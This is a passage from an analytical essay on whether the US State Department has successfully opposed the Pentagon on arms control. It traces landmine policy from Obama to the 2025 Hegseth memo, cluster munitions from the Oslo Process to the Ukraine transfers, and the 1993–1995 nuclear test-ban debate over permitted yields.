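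In May 2010, 68 senators wrote to Obama about the treaty, one more than the two thirds needed to approve it. Clinton never had that many. But the letter, as Human Rights Watch quotes it, expressed "strong support" for the review and confidence that the administration could overcome any obstacles to joining. That falls short of a promise to vote for ratification, and Obama never asked the Senate to vote.

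The review produced nothing until 2014. On 6 March that year General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called antipersonnel mines "an important tool in the arsenal". On 27 June the American ambassador to Mozambique told a treaty conference there that the United States would not make or buy any more, even to replace those that expired. The decision had little immediate effect on the military, which had bought none since 1997 and could still use the three million or so in its stockpile anywhere in the world. The Pentagon expected the stockpiled mines to start failing in about ten years and to be useless ten years after that. Dempsey's office backed the decision because it "protects current capabilities while we work towards a reliable and effective substitute".

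*Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden on Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (Hayden, 2014) announced the September limits, which took away a capability the military still had. Outside the Korean peninsula, American forces would no longer use the mines or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. They would also destroy any stocks not required for South Korea's defence. *Hagel Supports Changes to U.S. Policy on Landmines* (DoD News, 2014) reports that the Pentagon's press secretary said Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel fully supported the changes.

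Bromund (2020), in *The Trump Administration Is Right to Correct U.S. Landmine Policy*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says that Obama overruled the military. The paper's evidence is Dempsey's remark in March, plus studies by the National Research Council and NATO that found the mines tactically valuable. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Dempsey was defending the weapon six months before the September limits, and his office had endorsed the June ones. He may well have objected in private to the September limits, but no such objection is public. As a senator, Hagel had also co-sponsored Leahy's 1997 bill against the mines, so the arms-control side probably had an ally at the head of the Pentagon.

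State's arguments inside the review are even harder to establish. In public its spokesperson defended the Korea exception, saying that the peninsula presented "unique challenges". Human Rights Watch describes two apparent sticking points over Korea. One was that in a war an American general would command South Korean troops, who could lawfully use mines even if the United States had joined the treaty. The other was that American forces might want mines of their own against an invasion. Obama kept the exception. If Dempsey's defence of the weapon counts as an objection, 2014 was a partial win for the arms-control side, but no one can confidently credit it to State.

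The promise to destroy stocks had very little effect. Obama put the September limits into a formal directive only in January 2016. Congress then barred the Pentagon from destroying any of the mines until it finished a comprehensive study of landmine policy, according to Bromund. The stockpile held just over three million mines in 2014, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* reports an official estimate of three million in 2022.

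### The Pentagon takes over the policy

Trump left Obama's limits in place for three years. The Pentagon finished a landmine study in 2018, probably the one Congress had demanded, and on 31 January 2020 Trump cancelled the directive. The Pentagon clearly drove this decision. The White House based its announcement on the Defense Department's finding that the limits could put troops at "a severe disadvantage". In *Landmine Policy*, Mercado, then an acting assistant secretary of defense, called the mines a vital tool that the military could not responsibly give up. The questions and answers issued with that statement referred to a "critical capability gap".

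Then Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed the replacement, the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020). It allowed combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in each region, to authorise smart mines anywhere during "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances".

Trump also gave the defense secretary control of landmine policy. Presidents had set the rules since Clinton, which let State argue its position through the interagency process. The Pentagon now said that landmines, like all other conventional weapons, fell "squarely within the Secretary of Defense's responsibilities". A defense secretary can revise his own department's policy without taking it to the Principals Committee, so State lost its regular chance to object.

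The Pentagon argued that American mines were safe because each had only a six in a million chance of still being active after its set period. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute that opposed the change, answered that the newest of these mines date from 1997 and that their failure rates at that age are unpredictable.

### Biden's limits and his exception

Biden announced a review in April 2021 and restored the limits on 21 June 2022. The United States would not make, buy or export antipersonnel mines, and would use them only in Korea. The Pentagon issued its own rules for carrying out the policy in March 2023. The White House presented the policy as the administration's, and neither department's arguments in the review are public, so it's impossible to say whether State overcame any resistance.

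Biden broke his own limit on landmine transfers after two years and five months. His policy allowed transfers only for detecting, clearing or destroying mines, but in November 2024 he agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which belonged to the treaty banning them. He approved a second batch twelve days later. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that the administration called the transfers a "limited exception". Both Abramson and the Stimson Center attribute the decision to the administration and do not trace it to the State Department or the Pentagon.

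### The memo of December 2025

According to the Department of War (2025) memo that Pete Hegseth signed on 2 December, Trump had already rescinded Biden's policy and told the Pentagon to write a new one. The *Washington Post* reported the memo on 19 December. Hegseth asked for a recommendation within 90 days, which meant by 2 March 2026, but he also listed what he expected it to contain:

- no geographic limits on planning for landmines or using them;
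- authority for combatant commanders to decide on their use;
- destruction only of mines that are inoperable or unsafe;
- continued work on new "area denial" weapons, meaning mines and other devices that keep an enemy off a piece of ground.

That left the reviewers with little to decide. All of them came from the Pentagon: the under secretary for policy, officials responsible for weapons buying, research and cost analysis, the services, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Hegseth told the under secretary to consult other departments, "especially" State, about clearing unexploded ordnance, destroying conventional weapons and humanitarian demining, but State had no stated role in deciding whether to lay mines.

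An interim policy attached to the memo applies until Hegseth signs a new one. Much of it repeats Esper's text word for word. It keeps the ban on using persistent mines and the rule that every activated mine must be built to destroy itself within 30 days. Esper had told the services to keep destroying persistent mines in inactive stockpiles, but Hegseth told them to destroy only mines that no longer work or are unsafe. Any usable persistent mines still in storage can therefore stay there, which would make the ban on using them easier to reverse.

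No permanent policy appears to have followed in 2026. A month after the deadline, in its letter of 3 April, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still asking Hegseth what American policy was.

The letter followed reports from the war with Iran. Four munitions experts who reviewed photographs for the *Washington Post* identified American anti-tank mines near Shiraz in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026), a reprint of the *Post*'s report. Iran's state news agency said that explosive packages like these had killed at least one person. US Central Command declined to comment. The mines belong to the Gator, an air-dropped mixed system of the kind Clinton had tried to protect in 1997. The photographs show no antipersonnel mines, but a standard Gator bomb contains 72 anti-tank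 mines and 22 antipersonnel ones, according to The War Zone (2026). If American aircraft dropped that load, they did something that Biden's policy would have forbidden four months earlier. Neither that policy nor the Ottawa treaty would have prohibited dropping only anti-tank mines.

### A new argument from Europe

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that 162 countries were still in the treaty in November 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

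These departures help the Pentagon's case. For almost 30 years its main example of an ally that needed antipersonnel mines was South Korea, and now it has five more, all in NATO. The departures also weaken the argument that the United States should limit its mines so that allied forces can operate together. The treaty forbids its members to assist with banned activities, so an American unit that lays mines creates a legal problem for the allies beside it. The Baltic states, where American troops might have to fight, no longer have that problem, although most other NATO members still do.

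The European withdrawals do not explain the American reversal, though. Hegseth does not mention them, and his military argument for mines is almost identical to the one Esper made two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Why some limits lasted longer

| Limit | Legal form | In force | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to sign by 2006 if alternatives existed | Presidential policy | May 1998 to February 2004 | 5 years 9 months |
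| No new antipersonnel mines | Presidential policy | June 2014 to January 2020 | 5 years 7 months |
| No use outside Korea | Presidential policy | September 2014 to January 2020 | 5 years 4 months |
| Both limits, restored by Biden | Presidential policy | June 2022 to December 2025 | 3 years 5 months |
| No use of persistent mines | Executive policy | January 2011 to now | Nearly 16 years |
| Export moratorium | Statute | October 1992 to at least 2014 | At least 22 years |
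| Stronger CCW rules on mines | Treaty | Ratified May 1999, still binding | 27 years 6 months |

Trump could undo Biden's policy on his own, without announcing it, whereas repealing a statute normally requires a majority in both houses of Congress. A treaty binds a country under international law until it formally leaves. The Ottawa treaty requires six months' notice and does not let a country withdraw while it is fighting a war. When Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, the other members replied that the treaty did not allow suspension. The Baltic defence ministers recommended leaving in March 2025, and their countries were out nine months later, so a treaty can delay a government that is determined to leave but does not stop it.

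The export ban rested on both law and policy. Congress passed the moratorium in 1992, State issued the regulation suspending all licences, and Congress renewed the law several times. In 1997 Clinton added an executive ban that he called permanent. Human Rights Watch listed the renewals of the law in 2014, and the last one ran only until that year. If Congress let the law lapse, Biden's transfers to Ukraine violated only executive policy, which would explain how he could simply declare an exception.

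Legal form can't fully explain why some limits lasted longer than others, because the ban on persistent mines is only an executive policy and has lasted three times as long as Obama's limit on use. The obvious difference is that the Pentagon found the ban acceptable. Defense had also accepted the CCW rules before State negotiated them, and the export ban took no mines away from American units. None of these three long-lived limits constrained the military much. The United States has never had a binding limit on landmines that the Pentagon strongly opposed, so we can't tell from this history whether a statute or treaty would protect one.

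### A weapon the military rarely used

American forces scattered 117,634 self-destructing mines in Kuwait and Iraq in 1991. Since then they have acknowledged using only one antipersonnel mine, in Afghanistan in 2002, while special operations troops waited for a helicopter. For most of the period before September 2014 they could have used smart mines anywhere, and they could have done so again between January 2020 and June 2022. The limits on use outside Korea were in force for just under nine of the past twelve years, and there is no sign that they changed what American forces did in any battle.

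The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2002 that some commanders had been reluctant to use mines in the Gulf War because the mines hindered their own units and could kill their own troops. The Pentagon gave the auditors no data showing that the mines had caused any enemy casualties. Human Rights Watch says the treaty also made the mines shameful to use and awkward for allies.

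The Pentagon's answer is that mines are for a war against a larger army, and the United States has not fought one in that time. That is fair, and the Army does seem to be preparing for such a war. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) describes trials in Michigan in May of a driverless Volcano, a vehicle-mounted dispenser that can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres. Soldiers first fired it by remote control, and it later laid two minefields without human help.

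The American military has barely used landmines in thirty-five years, which still weakens the claim that Obama's limits created a critical gap. It also makes those limits a smaller victory for the arms-control side, because Obama was asking the military to give up a weapon it had almost stopped using.

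## Did the State Department oppose the Pentagon over cluster munitions?

There is no public evidence that the State Department opposed the Pentagon over cluster munitions. In 2007 and 2008, while many American allies were negotiating a ban, State Department officials defended the weapons at press briefings, at talks in Geneva and through embassies. The closest thing to a dispute came in 2023, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken had misgivings about giving the weapons to Ukraine, but he overcame them and recommended the transfer.

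### The weapon and the treaty

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in mid-air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Most types carry between a few dozen and several hundred bomblets. Armies value cluster munitions against troops and vehicles that are spread out, or whose exact position they don't know. Some bomblets land among civilians during the attack. Others fail to explode, then kill or injure people who come across them months or decades later.

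The dud rate is the share of bomblets that fail to explode. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), some manufacturers claim a rate of 2 to 5 percent, while specialists who clear battlefields have often reported 10 to 30 percent. Soft ground, trees and the age of the bomblet affect the rate.

Even a low dud rate leaves many live explosives. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009), a history of the treaty published by the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the example of the M30, an American artillery rocket that carries 404 bomblets. The Pentagon accepted a dud rate of 2 percent at the rocket's best ranges and 4 percent at shorter or longer ones. At 4 percent, each rocket leaves about 16 live bomblets, and a volley of 12 rockets leaves more than 190. If the rocket had met the 1 percent standard in most American policy on these weapons, the volley would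 still have left about 48.

The United States has never joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. The convention exempts a narrow class of weapons whose submunitions can each detect and attack a single target and have electronic features to destroy or deactivate themselves.

### From opposing talks to joining them

The modern campaign for a ban grew after the 2006 war in Lebanon, where Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions, some of them American, at towns and villages from which Hezbollah was launching rockets. American officials had to decide whether Israel had broken the conditions of sale. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *State Dept. to report today on Israeli cluster-bomb use* (2007), mid-level officials at both State and the Pentagon thought Israel had violated the agreements, while other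 officials in both departments thought it had acted in self-defence. The State Department sent Congress a preliminary finding of a possible violation, but officials expected little to come of it.

That argument concerned an ally's conduct. When it came to limiting the weapon itself, American diplomats at first helped block negotiations in the CCW, the consensus forum that now also hosts talks on autonomous weapons. Norway responded as Canada had on landmines, by starting separate negotiations for willing governments, known as the Oslo Process. At the first meeting, in February 2007, 46 governments promised to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians".

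By June the Oslo Process had about 70 participants, and the United States had changed its position. Ronald Bettauer, head of the American delegation to the CCW, announced that the United States would now support negotiations in the CCW. The Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Control Efforts Make Gains* (2007) reports that he cited other countries' worries and "our own concerns about the humanitarian implications of these weapons". He also said the United States had "taken no position as to the outcome".

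Some diplomats suspected the United States of what Borrie describes as diplomatic "ping-pong", in which a government keeps a second forum alive to give its friends a reason not to commit to the first. The timing supports this suspicion, because the United States had resisted any negotiation on cluster munitions in November 2006, and the main change by the following June was the growth of the Oslo Process.

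The Americans still had a fair argument for the CCW, which was that it included Russia and China. They had made the same argument for the Geneva talks on landmines. Feickert (2009) writes in *Cluster Munitions* that Russia and the United States had supposedly accepted a draft in November 2008 that would have made both overhaul their stocks significantly. Some governments from the Oslo Process rejected it. The CCW talks continued until 2011 but never produced an agreement.

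### Lobbying the allies

State's main concern about the Oslo treaty was interoperability, the ability of allied forces to operate together. Like the landmine treaty, the draft reprinted in Human Rights Watch's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2008) forbade members to "assist, encourage or induce" others in banned activities. An allied officer who helped plan a joint operation might therefore face prosecution if American forces fired cluster shells during it.

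American diplomats raised this with Norway in 2007, without success. According to a cable from the US Embassy in Oslo (2007), the Norwegians replied that they had copied the clause on criminal penalties directly from the landmine treaty, and that the landmine treaty had not damaged the alliance. They asked for specific examples of the harm the Americans expected.

Later that year, American embassies gave officials in at least some NATO countries a paper called "Potential Effects of Criminalizing NATO Interoperability". Borrie, who saw a copy, quotes its answer to the Norwegian point, which was that the allies could tolerate the landmine treaty only because they did not consider mines central to their operations, whereas cluster munitions were "more mission critical". The paper also warned of problems with joint planning, training, procurement and logistics.

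It's hard to say how much of the allies' later concern came from this lobbying. Australia and Britain had military lawyers who could have found the same problem themselves. By January 2008, interoperability was one of Australia's three "red line" issues in the talks, according to the US Embassy in Canberra's *Cluster Munitions* (2008).

In public, State officials made much the same case as the Pentagon would have. Richard Kidd, who ran the State Department office that pays to clear unexploded weapons, wrote in April 2008 that American forces could not fight without at least the possibility of using cluster munitions, which in some cases made up half of the artillery and rocket support for ground units. On 21 May, during the final negotiations in Dublin, Acting Assistant Secretary Stephen Mull told reporters that a ban was impossible because the weapons had "a certain military utility". AFP's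 *US opposes cluster bomb ban, backs 'technological fixes'* (2008) reported that he preferred "technological fixes".

Mull also warned that the draft treaty would stop its members from cooperating militarily with countries outside it, even on humanitarian and peacekeeping missions (JURIST's *Cluster bomb ban would impede humanitarian efforts* (2008)). That was an exaggeration, because the clause covered only help with banned activities. But the allies wanted reassurance, and Article 21 of the final treaty gave it to them by letting members take part in military operations with non-members that may use cluster munitions. The article met the United States' most important demand, even though the United States did not attend the conference. Norway accepted it "reluctantly", according to the US State Department's *Demarche to Norway Regarding Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008).

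Next, State tried to secure a generous reading of the article. Two days before the signing ceremony, it sent embassies its *Demarche to NATO and Coalition Partners on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), which said that allied personnel should be barred only from using the weapons themselves or directly requesting their use. State asked the embassies to ensure that host governments consulted the United States before doing anything that would affect military cooperation. In the background section, it argued that doing without cluster munitions would endanger American and allied soldiers, and that alternatives such as carpet bombing could be worse for civilians.

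The lobbying did not always succeed. The US State Department's *Demarche to Afghanistan On Cluster Munitions* (2008) records that Afghanistan signed the convention in December 2008 after telling the Americans that it would not. American forces also removed their cluster munitions from Norway in 2010.

### Was there a private disagreement?

No evidence has come to light that the State Department opposed the Pentagon over cluster munitions. The leaked cables contain no complaint from State about the Pentagon's position, but they would be unlikely to. Most are instructions to embassies, written after Washington had settled its position, and the December cable also went to the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office. If an official had argued for the treaty in an earlier meeting, the cables would not show it. State may also have pushed for the change of position in June 2007, which would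 have been a modest success for the arms-control side, but nobody has published a document that shows this.

The position also stayed the same after the presidency changed parties. In November 2009 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under Obama, said that American security interests "cannot be fully ensured consistent with the terms" of the treaty. The events of 2007 and 2008 therefore do not count as a real dispute between the two departments.

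Part of the explanation may be that State's political-military bureau, which Mull led and which included Kidd's office, handled the subject. The bureau works closely with the Pentagon and manages arms sales, so its officials spend much of their time on the needs of armed forces. Another likely reason is that State had few decisions to contest, because the Pentagon set the rules on cluster munitions, whereas the White House set most landmine policy.

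### The Pentagon's rules for itself

In 2001 Defense Secretary William Cohen ordered that new submunitions have a dud rate below 1 percent starting in fiscal year 2005. The order did not apply to the existing stockpile, but it limited purchases because manufacturers struggled to meet the standard and most production stopped. Production of the M30 rocket continued for a while under a waiver, but in December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying the version with bomblets because its dud rate reached 5 percent.

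Defense Secretary Robert Gates went much further on 19 June 2008, three weeks after negotiators in Dublin agreed on the treaty. After 2018, his policy would bar American forces from using any cluster munition with a dud rate above 1 percent, with no waivers. Until then, a combatant commander had to approve each use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Cluster Use Alleged; U.S. Clarifies Policy* (2008). State's diplomats repeatedly cited the promise as proof that the United States took civilian harm seriously. The US State Department's *Guidance on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) lists it first among the American efforts that embassies were to mention.

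Gates had promised to give up nearly all of the Pentagon's cluster munitions. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2023) reproduces a 2004 inventory of 5.5 million cluster munitions containing 728.5 million bomblets. In 2011 the Pentagon's arms sales agency said that only one family of weapons, the air-dropped Sensor Fuzed Weapon, met the 1 percent standard. The 2004 inventory listed 3,099 of them, about one in every 1,800 munitions. The Army, which owned most of the stockpile, would have needed a new generation of shells and rockets within ten years.

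The Pentagon did not get replacements in time. On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled it. In his memo, he blamed years of underspending on replacements and adversaries' growing strength. He and the admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific later cited a possible war with North Korea. A Pentagon spokesman said that getting rid of the old weapons would create "a critical capability gap" (Doubleday, 2017, *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*).

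Under Shanahan's policy, commanders can use the old weapons in an emergency, and the Pentagon will keep them until it has enough better ones, with no new deadline. The policy kept the rule for new purchases but loosened it. A new weapon must have a dud rate of no more than 1 percent, carry specified safety features such as electronic self-destruction, or fall outside the treaty's ban.

The Gates promise complicates the lesson from landmines, where the limits that lasted were the ones the Pentagon accepted. The Pentagon made this promise itself, yet it was cancelled before it took full effect. The landmine limits probably lasted because the military already had smart mines when it gave up persistent ones, whereas Gates gave up a weapon that commanders still wanted and relied on his successors to find a substitute.

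### What Congress limited

Senators Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy tried to restrict cluster munition exports in September 2006, soon after the war in Lebanon, but lost the vote. In December 2007 Congress approved a one-year ban on exporting cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1 percent. Buyers of those still allowed had to agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets and away from civilians, as the Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Talks Gain Steam* (2008) reported. Congress has since put similar language into its annual spending laws.

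The limit left only one weapon that officially qualified for sale, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which the United States agreed to sell to seven buyers between 2008 and 2015. One buyer was Saudi Arabia, whose coalition used it in Yemen. After reports of attacks in civilian areas, Obama suspended transfers of cluster munitions to the Saudis in May 2016. Three months later Textron, the last American manufacturer, said it was ending production because orders had fallen and the political climate made sales hard to approve.

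Congress limited exports of cluster munitions but never put the same limit on American forces. A 2007 bill from Feinstein and Leahy would have barred those forces from using less reliable cluster munitions, and from using any cluster munitions where civilians were known to be present, but it did not come to a vote that year. Legislators were apparently more willing to restrict foreign buyers than American forces. Even the export rule depended on test results, and Borrie thinks the rule's supporters never seriously questioned them.

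### Blinken and the shells for Ukraine

Ukraine began asking for American cluster munitions in 2022, and the Biden administration hesitated for months. Officials outside the State Department had qualms too. Biden himself was reluctant, and Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, said that officials had "wrestled with the moral issues". Russia was already using cluster munitions on a large scale, and Ukraine had used some of its own.

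Officials changed their minds when Ukraine began to run out of ordinary artillery shells during a counteroffensive. The United States and its allies could not make them fast enough, but the Pentagon had hundreds of thousands of cluster shells in storage. According to KSL's *US sending cluster munitions banned by over 100 nations to Ukraine*, a reprint of a CNN report, the Pentagon recommended sending these at least until the supply of ordinary shells recovered.

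The looming shortage also helped Blinken overcome his humanitarian concerns, as did Kyiv's promises about how it would use the weapons, according to a senior State Department official cited in *Tortured path to US decision to send Ukraine cluster munitions*. The official spoke anonymously and had an obvious interest in showing that Blinken had taken those concerns seriously. But The Japan Times also reported that Blinken and other senior aides recommended the transfer despite deep reservations. By the time Biden approved it in July 2023, his national security team was unanimous in recommending it.

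Ukraine gave its assurances in writing, and the agreement is classified. Kahl said that Ukrainian forces would not fire the shells in towns where civilians lived and would record where they used them, so that clearance teams could find the duds later. Ukraine's defence minister said publicly that his forces would not use them on Russia's own territory. In August, Ukraine sent its first report on their use, according to *U.S. Says Ukraine Gives Cluster Munitions Assurances* (Rosa Hernández, 2023).

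The dud rate was harder to settle. The Pentagon said tests between 1998 and 2020 showed a rate of no more than 2.35 percent, but the *New York Times* reported 14 percent or more in real conditions. For the M864, one of the shells, which carries 72 bomblets, that is the difference between fewer than two duds per shell and at least ten. A defence official told CNN that crews had fired 40 shells from each of 11 batches, but did not say whether they had tested them in different weather or terrain.

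Even the lower figure exceeded the 1 percent limit on exports. Biden got around the law by invoking Section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president provide aid despite export restrictions if he finds it vital to national security. On 13 July the House voted 276 to 147 against a proposal to stop the transfers. Two thirds of those who supported the proposal were Republicans.

Blinken defended the decision on television as a "difficult but necessary choice" and said every ally he had spoken to understood it (Ukrainska Pravda's *Allies understand why US provides Ukraine with cluster munitions* (2023)). But several allies had told Washington they opposed the use of these weapons. The stopgap lasted longer than the "months" National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had mentioned. The administration sent missiles with cluster warheads that autumn and approved more shells in 2024.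 In September 2024, Blinken himself announced another package that included cluster munitions.

Blinken's doubts are the best evidence of a State Department objection in the history of American policy on cluster munitions. They may have contributed to the delay and perhaps to the conditions, but Biden and Kahl had doubts too. The doubts did not become a dispute between departments, since no department was asking Biden to refuse when the decision reached him.

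### Buying a new generation

The Pentagon's 2017 policy still appears to be in force, and the military has begun buying cluster munitions again. In September 2025 it signed a $210 million contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a new artillery shell called the XM1208. The Intercept (2026) revealed the deal the following February. Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), two House Democrats, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for details in a letter, which noted that the contract allows up to $829.1 million in orders. The Army has also looked for companies that could make at least 30,000 of the shells a year in the United States, according to Responsible Statecraft.

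Each XM1208 releases nine bomblets, compared with 72 or 88 in the shells it is meant to replace. The Army chose the design to comply with the Pentagon's rule on new purchases, and if the bomblets work as intended, they should leave far fewer duds. The treaty would probably still ban the shell, because its exemption requires submunitions that each find a single target, and the Army wants the shell for attacking "imprecisely located enemies within an area". Three days after The Intercept's report, Human Rights Watch said in *US* (2026) that the purchase would further weaken the norms protecting civilians. No public objection from the State Department has appeared.

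## How did the nuclear test ban win inside the executive branch and fail in the Senate?

In August 1995 Bill Clinton committed the United States to seeking a ban on every nuclear explosion, however small. The Pentagon had spent that summer arguing for tests of up to 500 tons. Four years later the Senate rejected the resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) by 51 votes to 48.

The test ban is a poor example of State opposing the Pentagon. ACDA and the Energy Department led the winning side in 1995, while much of the State Department seems to have agreed with the Pentagon. The arms-control side lost in the Senate in 1999 even though the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs testified for the treaty.

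### Congress makes testing the exception

Presidents since Eisenhower had talked about a full test ban but achieved only partial ones. In 1992 Congress passed an amendment by Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell that suspended American tests for nine months, then allowed at most 15 more, and ended testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. George H. W. Bush signed it reluctantly in October. The last American test had taken place in September.

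The laboratories, which until then could keep testing unless a president stopped them, now needed a permitted reason for each test and a president willing to defend it to Congress. In spring 1993 they asked for all 15 tests: six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain, which tested its warheads in Nevada.

The request went to Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, a lawyer and former utility executive with no background in nuclear weapons. She astonished her staff by not signing it, and called a meeting to hear both sides. Von Hippel (2019), a Princeton physicist who was there to argue against the tests, describes the meeting from memory in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*.

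The laboratories had trouble meeting the terms of the law. The law allowed a safety test only to add a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. The only feature they proposed was a less sensitive explosive for the Navy's missile warheads, which the Navy had already refused because heavier warheads would shorten the missiles' range. A reliability test required the president to certify a vital national interest, and the laboratories didn't seem to have a particular fault in mind.

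Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades, wanted the tests because he thought the laboratory directors would not back a treaty in the Senate without them. O'Leary was unconvinced. Al Narath, who ran the Sandia laboratory, then said in effect that if the laboratories got as much money for not testing as for testing, "we could see it your way."

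O'Leary took her conclusion to the National Security Council, where the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of state all opposed her, but Clinton sided with her. This account comes from von Hippel, who heard it second-hand. If it is right, the State Department was on the losing side of the first big decision about the test ban.

On 3 July 1993, Clinton extended the testing moratorium. He said that more tests might improve safety and reliability somewhat, but that they would encourage other countries to test and would undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He also threatened to prepare for new tests if another country broke the moratorium. China tested in October, but the United States still did not resume testing.

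### Four pounds

When negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994, the United States wanted a "comprehensive" ban that would still permit nuclear tests with a yield of up to four pounds of TNT. These are called hydronuclear tests. *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) describes how scientists alter a warhead so that its chain reaction starts but stays very small. Chemical explosives squeeze the core until the metal flows like a liquid, hence "hydro." The fission may melt the core but doesn't release enough energy to make it explode like a bomb. Instruments count the neutrons and gamma rays, and the scientists compare the readings with their computer models' predictions.

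The four-pound figure came from a safety rule. If a warhead's chemical explosive goes off by accident at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds must be less than one in a million.

In spring 1994 the Pentagon, on the advice of Los Alamos, asked to run hydronuclear tests on every type of warhead before the treaty was finished. The results would serve as benchmarks for checking the warheads as they aged. Scientists at Livermore doubted that this would work, because the measurements had an uncertainty of at least 10 percent. Cochran and Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, add that any decay large enough to show up in such a test would also show up when technicians took a warhead apart and X-rayed it. The council campaigned against the tests, but this argument relies on Livermore's figures. The administration put off the decision until 1997.

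Other nuclear powers said they could learn little from tests with a four-pound yield, since they lacked American equipment and computers. According to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report by ACRONYM, a British disarmament group that followed the talks, Britain favoured a limit of 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia at least ten tons and France 100 to 300 tons. China officially wanted no nuclear yield, but seemed privately interested in several hundred tons. ACRONYM thought China's official position was mainly meant to block a low threshold that would help only the Americans.

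### The ten-year exit and a private promise

The United States also proposed letting any member leave the treaty at a conference ten years after it took effect. Unlike the usual right to withdraw, which the treaty would still include, this would not require a member to claim that its "supreme national interests" were at stake. The idea came from the Pentagon, which feared that a future president would hesitate to call a faulty warhead a threat to supreme national interests.

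On 30 January 1995, Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, dropped the proposal and announced that Clinton considered a safe and reliable stockpile to be a supreme national interest, which directly addressed the Pentagon's worry. Cochran and Paine report that, as part of the bargain, the White House also secretly promised the Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary that they could reopen the question of permitted yields after a conference that spring on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

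The NPT obliges most countries to do without nuclear weapons, and at a conference in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. Many of them saw a test ban as the nuclear powers' side of the deal, so an American demand for bigger tests would have been badly timed. Cochran and Paine wrote in April that senior officials in the defense secretary's office, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department favoured a limit of 300 tons and were waiting for the conference to end before seeking it. They cited no document for this, but events soon supported their account.

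### The dispute of summer 1995

The conference extended the NPT indefinitely in May, and its members agreed to complete a test ban by 1996. In October, ACRONYM reported that after the conference the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs had begun "pushing hard" for tests of up to 500 tons, more than 250,000 times the four pounds that American diplomats were defending in Geneva.

The number had a technical basis. The first stage of a modern warhead is a small fission bomb that gets much of its power from a few grams of hydrogen gas in its core. The gas starts to burn when the explosive yield reaches a few hundred tons, a process called boosting. Engineers who see boosting start can estimate whether the stage would reach full power. Without boosting, the second stage may not ignite and the weapon could be a dud.

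The best account of who took which position in 1995 comes from Lieutenant Colonel Leo Florick, who had worked on nuclear weapons policy at the Pentagon. He disliked the outcome, and in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments* (1996) he argued for allowing tests below one kiloton.

| Who | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon civilians | Up to 500 tons, until Defense Secretary Perry gave way | ACRONYM; Franklin Miller's recollection |
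| Joint Chiefs | Up to 500 tons | ACRONYM |
| State Department | For low-yield tests, with some officials opposed to 500 tons | Florick; ACRONYM |
| ACDA | Zero | Florick |
| Energy Department headquarters | Zero | Florick |
| Weapons laboratories | Low-yield tests, until their directors accepted zero | Florick; Miller's recollection |

The State Department's position is the least certain. Florick says the department favoured low-yield tests in the final rounds, while ACRONYM says "sections of the State Department" opposed the 500-ton limit. Both accounts could be true if the department's leaders leaned towards the Pentagon and some of their staff did not. Nobody has published a State Department memo from that summer that would settle the question.

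Miller, then a senior Pentagon official, proposed the low-yield tests himself. He described the episode at a December 2025 symposium, published as Trachtenberg (2026), *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?*. By his account, Perry supported the tests, and so did the British and French leaders, who wrote to Clinton. The laboratory directors also supported them until O'Leary threatened them with massive budget cuts. After they backed down, Perry had no technical authority left to cite and reluctantly accepted a zero-yield ban.

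This account comes from one participant, who was on the losing side and told it thirty years later, but it fits the other evidence. Florick also wrote that Energy headquarters had overruled the laboratories, and von Hippel's story about Narath suggests that funding could change their position. O'Leary had this power because the laboratories belonged to her department. A secretary of state had no such power over the people whose judgement the Pentagon relied on.

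### Why Clinton chose zero

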